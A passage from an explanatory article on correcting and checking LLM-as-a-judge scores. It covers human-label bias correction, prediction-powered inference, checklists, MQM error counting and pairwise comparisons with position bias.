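Adding the average difference between human and model scores on 100 essays to each model score cut incorrect fails to 10% of essays, but raised incorrect passes from 1% to 16%. About a quarter of the essays were still on the wrong side of the pass mark.

A correction also has to be redone when the judge changes. The update from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 lowered scores by 133 points, and a new correction for each version removed this apparent decline almost exactly, on average. One way to notice such changes, suggested in the audit, is to keep a fixed set of essays and rescore them from time to time. For four of the five version changes studied, twenty essays were enough to detect the change at least 86% of the time. The smallest change, 19 points,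 required about 100 essays.

### Correcting an average

Often only the average score matters, and then no curve is necessary. The corrected average is

judge's average over all items + average of (human − judge) over the labelled items

In its basic form, prediction-powered inference corrects a judge's average score using a small set of human ratings. Suppose a judge gives 10,000 answers an average of 7.9, and people rate a random 200 of them 0.8 points lower on average than the judge did. The corrected average is 7.9 − 0.8 = 7.1. As *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) explains, the small human set measures the judge's systematic error, and the large judged set reduces the variance.

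The standard error of the result is approximately

√(d² / 200 + s² / 10,000)

where d is the standard deviation of the human–judge differences and s that of the judge's scores. If d is 1.5 and s is 1.2, the standard error is 0.107, which gives a 95% interval of about 6.9 to 7.3. Nearly all of it comes from the 200 labelled answers. Having the judge score a million answers would only reduce it to 0.106, whereas 800 human ratings would halve it.

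One could also ignore the judge and average the 200 human ratings. The correction is more precise than that average only if the differences between human and judge scores vary less than the human ratings do. When the two sets of scores are equally spread out, this requires a correlation above 0.5 between them. The essay judges, with correlations of 0.47 to 0.56, would have added almost no precision. More refined versions of the correction give a weak judge less weight, so that it adds less noise to the estimate.

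Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, studied the same choice for verdicts of "correct" or "incorrect". Their correction is

true share correct = (judged share + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

where q₁ is the share of correct answers that the judge accepts, and q₀ is the share of incorrect answers that it rejects. If a judge accepts 90% of correct answers, rejects 70% of incorrect ones and marks 60% of all answers correct, the true share is 0.3 / 0.6 = 50%.

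They then tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers. None was accurate enough to make the corrected result more precise than the human votes alone, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On AlpacaEval, an easier test, even GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough.

The correction is still far safer than reporting the judge's uncorrected figure. In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026), which used GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as judges, the uncorrected 90% intervals never contained the true value when the judge's bias was substantial. The corrected intervals contained it about as often as they should.

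Adding the average difference works only if the labelled items resemble the rest. Suppose the judge in the example above was checked on a set where only 25% of the answers were correct. It would overstate the share correct there by 20 points instead of 10, and the corrected figure would be 40% instead of 50%. The formula with q₀ and q₁ would still give 50%, as long as the judge accepts and rejects each kind of answer at the same rates in both sets. Labelling a random sample of the items avoids the problem.

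### Checklists

A user can replace an overall score with a checklist of narrow criteria and count how many an answer meets. *OpenBioRQ* (2026), a test on unsolved biomedical questions, gives each question a checklist that stays fixed once written. A criterion might require the answer to acknowledge a particular gap in the evidence. The judge marks each criterion as met, partly met or not met (1, 0.5 or 0). Replacing general quality scores with these checklists raised the rank correlation between judges from 0.35 to 0.82.

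That is a large gain in agreement, but *OpenBioRQ* has not yet compared the scores with human experts' scores. Judges that use the same checklist can all miss problems that it leaves out.

A checklist is steadier than a single score only if its criteria are clear enough for the judge to repeat its verdicts. If each of ten verdicts has an independent 10% chance of changing from its usual value, the total has a standard deviation of 0.95 points out of 10, more than the 0.6 points that Yagubyan measured for plain 1–10 scores. With a 2% chance, the standard deviation falls to 0.44.

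Errors on a checklist don't necessarily cancel out. If an answer meets five of ten criteria, and the judge wrongly accepts 20% of unmet criteria but wrongly rejects only 5% of met ones, the expected total is 5.75 instead of 5. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) recommends measuring both error rates for each line of the checklist so that a team can see which lines to rewrite. Measuring them requires human labels, because repeated runs of one prompt reveal only the random part of the error.

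Writing a checklist for every question takes work, and the number of requests grows if the judge answers each line separately. Asking for all the answers in one reply takes fewer requests, but it made GPT-4o much less accurate in the test by Huynh and colleagues.

### Counting errors

When grading a translation, a judge can list the errors, and the MQM formula can turn them into a score by deducting 5 points for a major error, 1 for a minor one and 0.1 for a punctuation error. The list makes the score easier to check, but a small disagreement about severity can change the score a lot. For example, a translation with one major and three minor errors loses 8 points, but only 4 if the judge calls the major error minor.

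Almaghout and colleagues compared the errors that four judges marked with those marked by professional annotators. The figures are F1 scores, where 1 means two annotators marked overlapping passages every time.

| Type of error | Two human annotators | Judge and human |
|---|---|---|
| Any | 0.51 | 0.39–0.44 |
| Major | 0.45 | 0.31–0.43 |
| Minor | 0.33 | 0.12–0.17 |
| Punctuation | 0.28 | 0.02–0.06 |

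The judges came fairly close to people on major errors but missed or misplaced most of the minor ones. This is a growing problem because good translation systems now differ mainly in minor errors. The human annotators did not agree well either. Alpha for the final scores was far below 0.667 for every combination of people and judges, so counting errors does not by itself produce a reliable score.

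When judges using this format gave the position of an error as character numbers, at least 80% of the positions did not match the words they quoted, so the researchers had to search for the quoted words instead.

Human annotators can revise a model's list of errors instead of starting from scratch. In a 2025 study by Riley and colleagues, cited by Almaghout and colleagues, this improved the quality of the annotations and took up to 12% less time.

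### Comparing answers directly

The best way to break ties is to have the model compare the two answers directly. In Landesberg's test, GPT-5 gave most pairs of answers the same score. When it compared the tied answers directly, it picked one in 97.9% of the pairs where one was better, and its pick was usually right.

Whether comparing two answers directly works better than scoring each one separately depends on the judge. In tests by Wang and colleagues, GPT-4o was right on 90.5% of RewardBench pairs when it compared answers without reasoning first, and on 88.0% with expected scores. Llama 3.1 8B did worse when it compared answers (68.6%, against 79.3% with expected scores), perhaps because a small model struggles to consider two texts at once.

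Comparisons can also be inconsistent, because a judge may change its verdict when the answers swap places. Yang and colleagues found that this happened in 32.0% of pairs for Qwen3 1.7B and in 14.7% even for MiniMax-M2.7, a much stronger judge. Irrelevant features can also sway a comparison. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) reports that making the worse answer more assertive changed judges' preferences far more often when they compared answers than when they scored them separately.

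Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, argue that changes of verdict do less damage than their number suggests. They use the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each text a strength and turns the difference D between two strengths into a probability of winning:

1 / (1 + e^(−D))

If two texts differ by 0.2, the better one wins 55% of the time, so a changed verdict is unsurprising and barely affects the ranking. A wrong verdict harms the ranking much more when the texts differ by 3, because the better one should then win 95% of the time.

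Six judges compared 200 school texts that teachers had already ranked by how easy they were to understand. The judges saw each pair in both orders. The table shows how often four of the judges picked the same text both times, and how well the final ranking matched the teachers'.

| Judge | Same verdict, all pairs | Closest quarter | Furthest quarter | Rank correlation with teachers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
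| Gemma 3 12B | 76% | 57% | 96% | 0.83 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 80% | 66% | 96% | 0.83 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 78% | 72% | 90% | 0.69 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 22% | 9% | 46% | 0.68 |

Gemma 3 4B nearly always picked whichever text came first, yet its ranking was almost as good as GPT-5.4-nano's. Across both of the study's datasets, consistency on the pairs furthest apart predicted the quality of a ranking well (a correlation of 0.90), while consistency on all pairs predicted it less well (0.56). There were only 12 combinations of judge and dataset, so the 0.56 correlation could be due to chance.

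The argument is convincing for a mixed batch of school texts, but less so for comparing the top models on a leaderboard, where nearly every pair is close, as Brocai and Becker acknowledge.

Comparisons also take many more requests. Scoring 22 answers takes 22, while comparing every pair in both orders takes 462. A ranking also doesn't show whether any of the answers are good, since the best of ten poor essays still comes first. Anyone who needs a pass mark has to include some essays with known human scores in the comparison.
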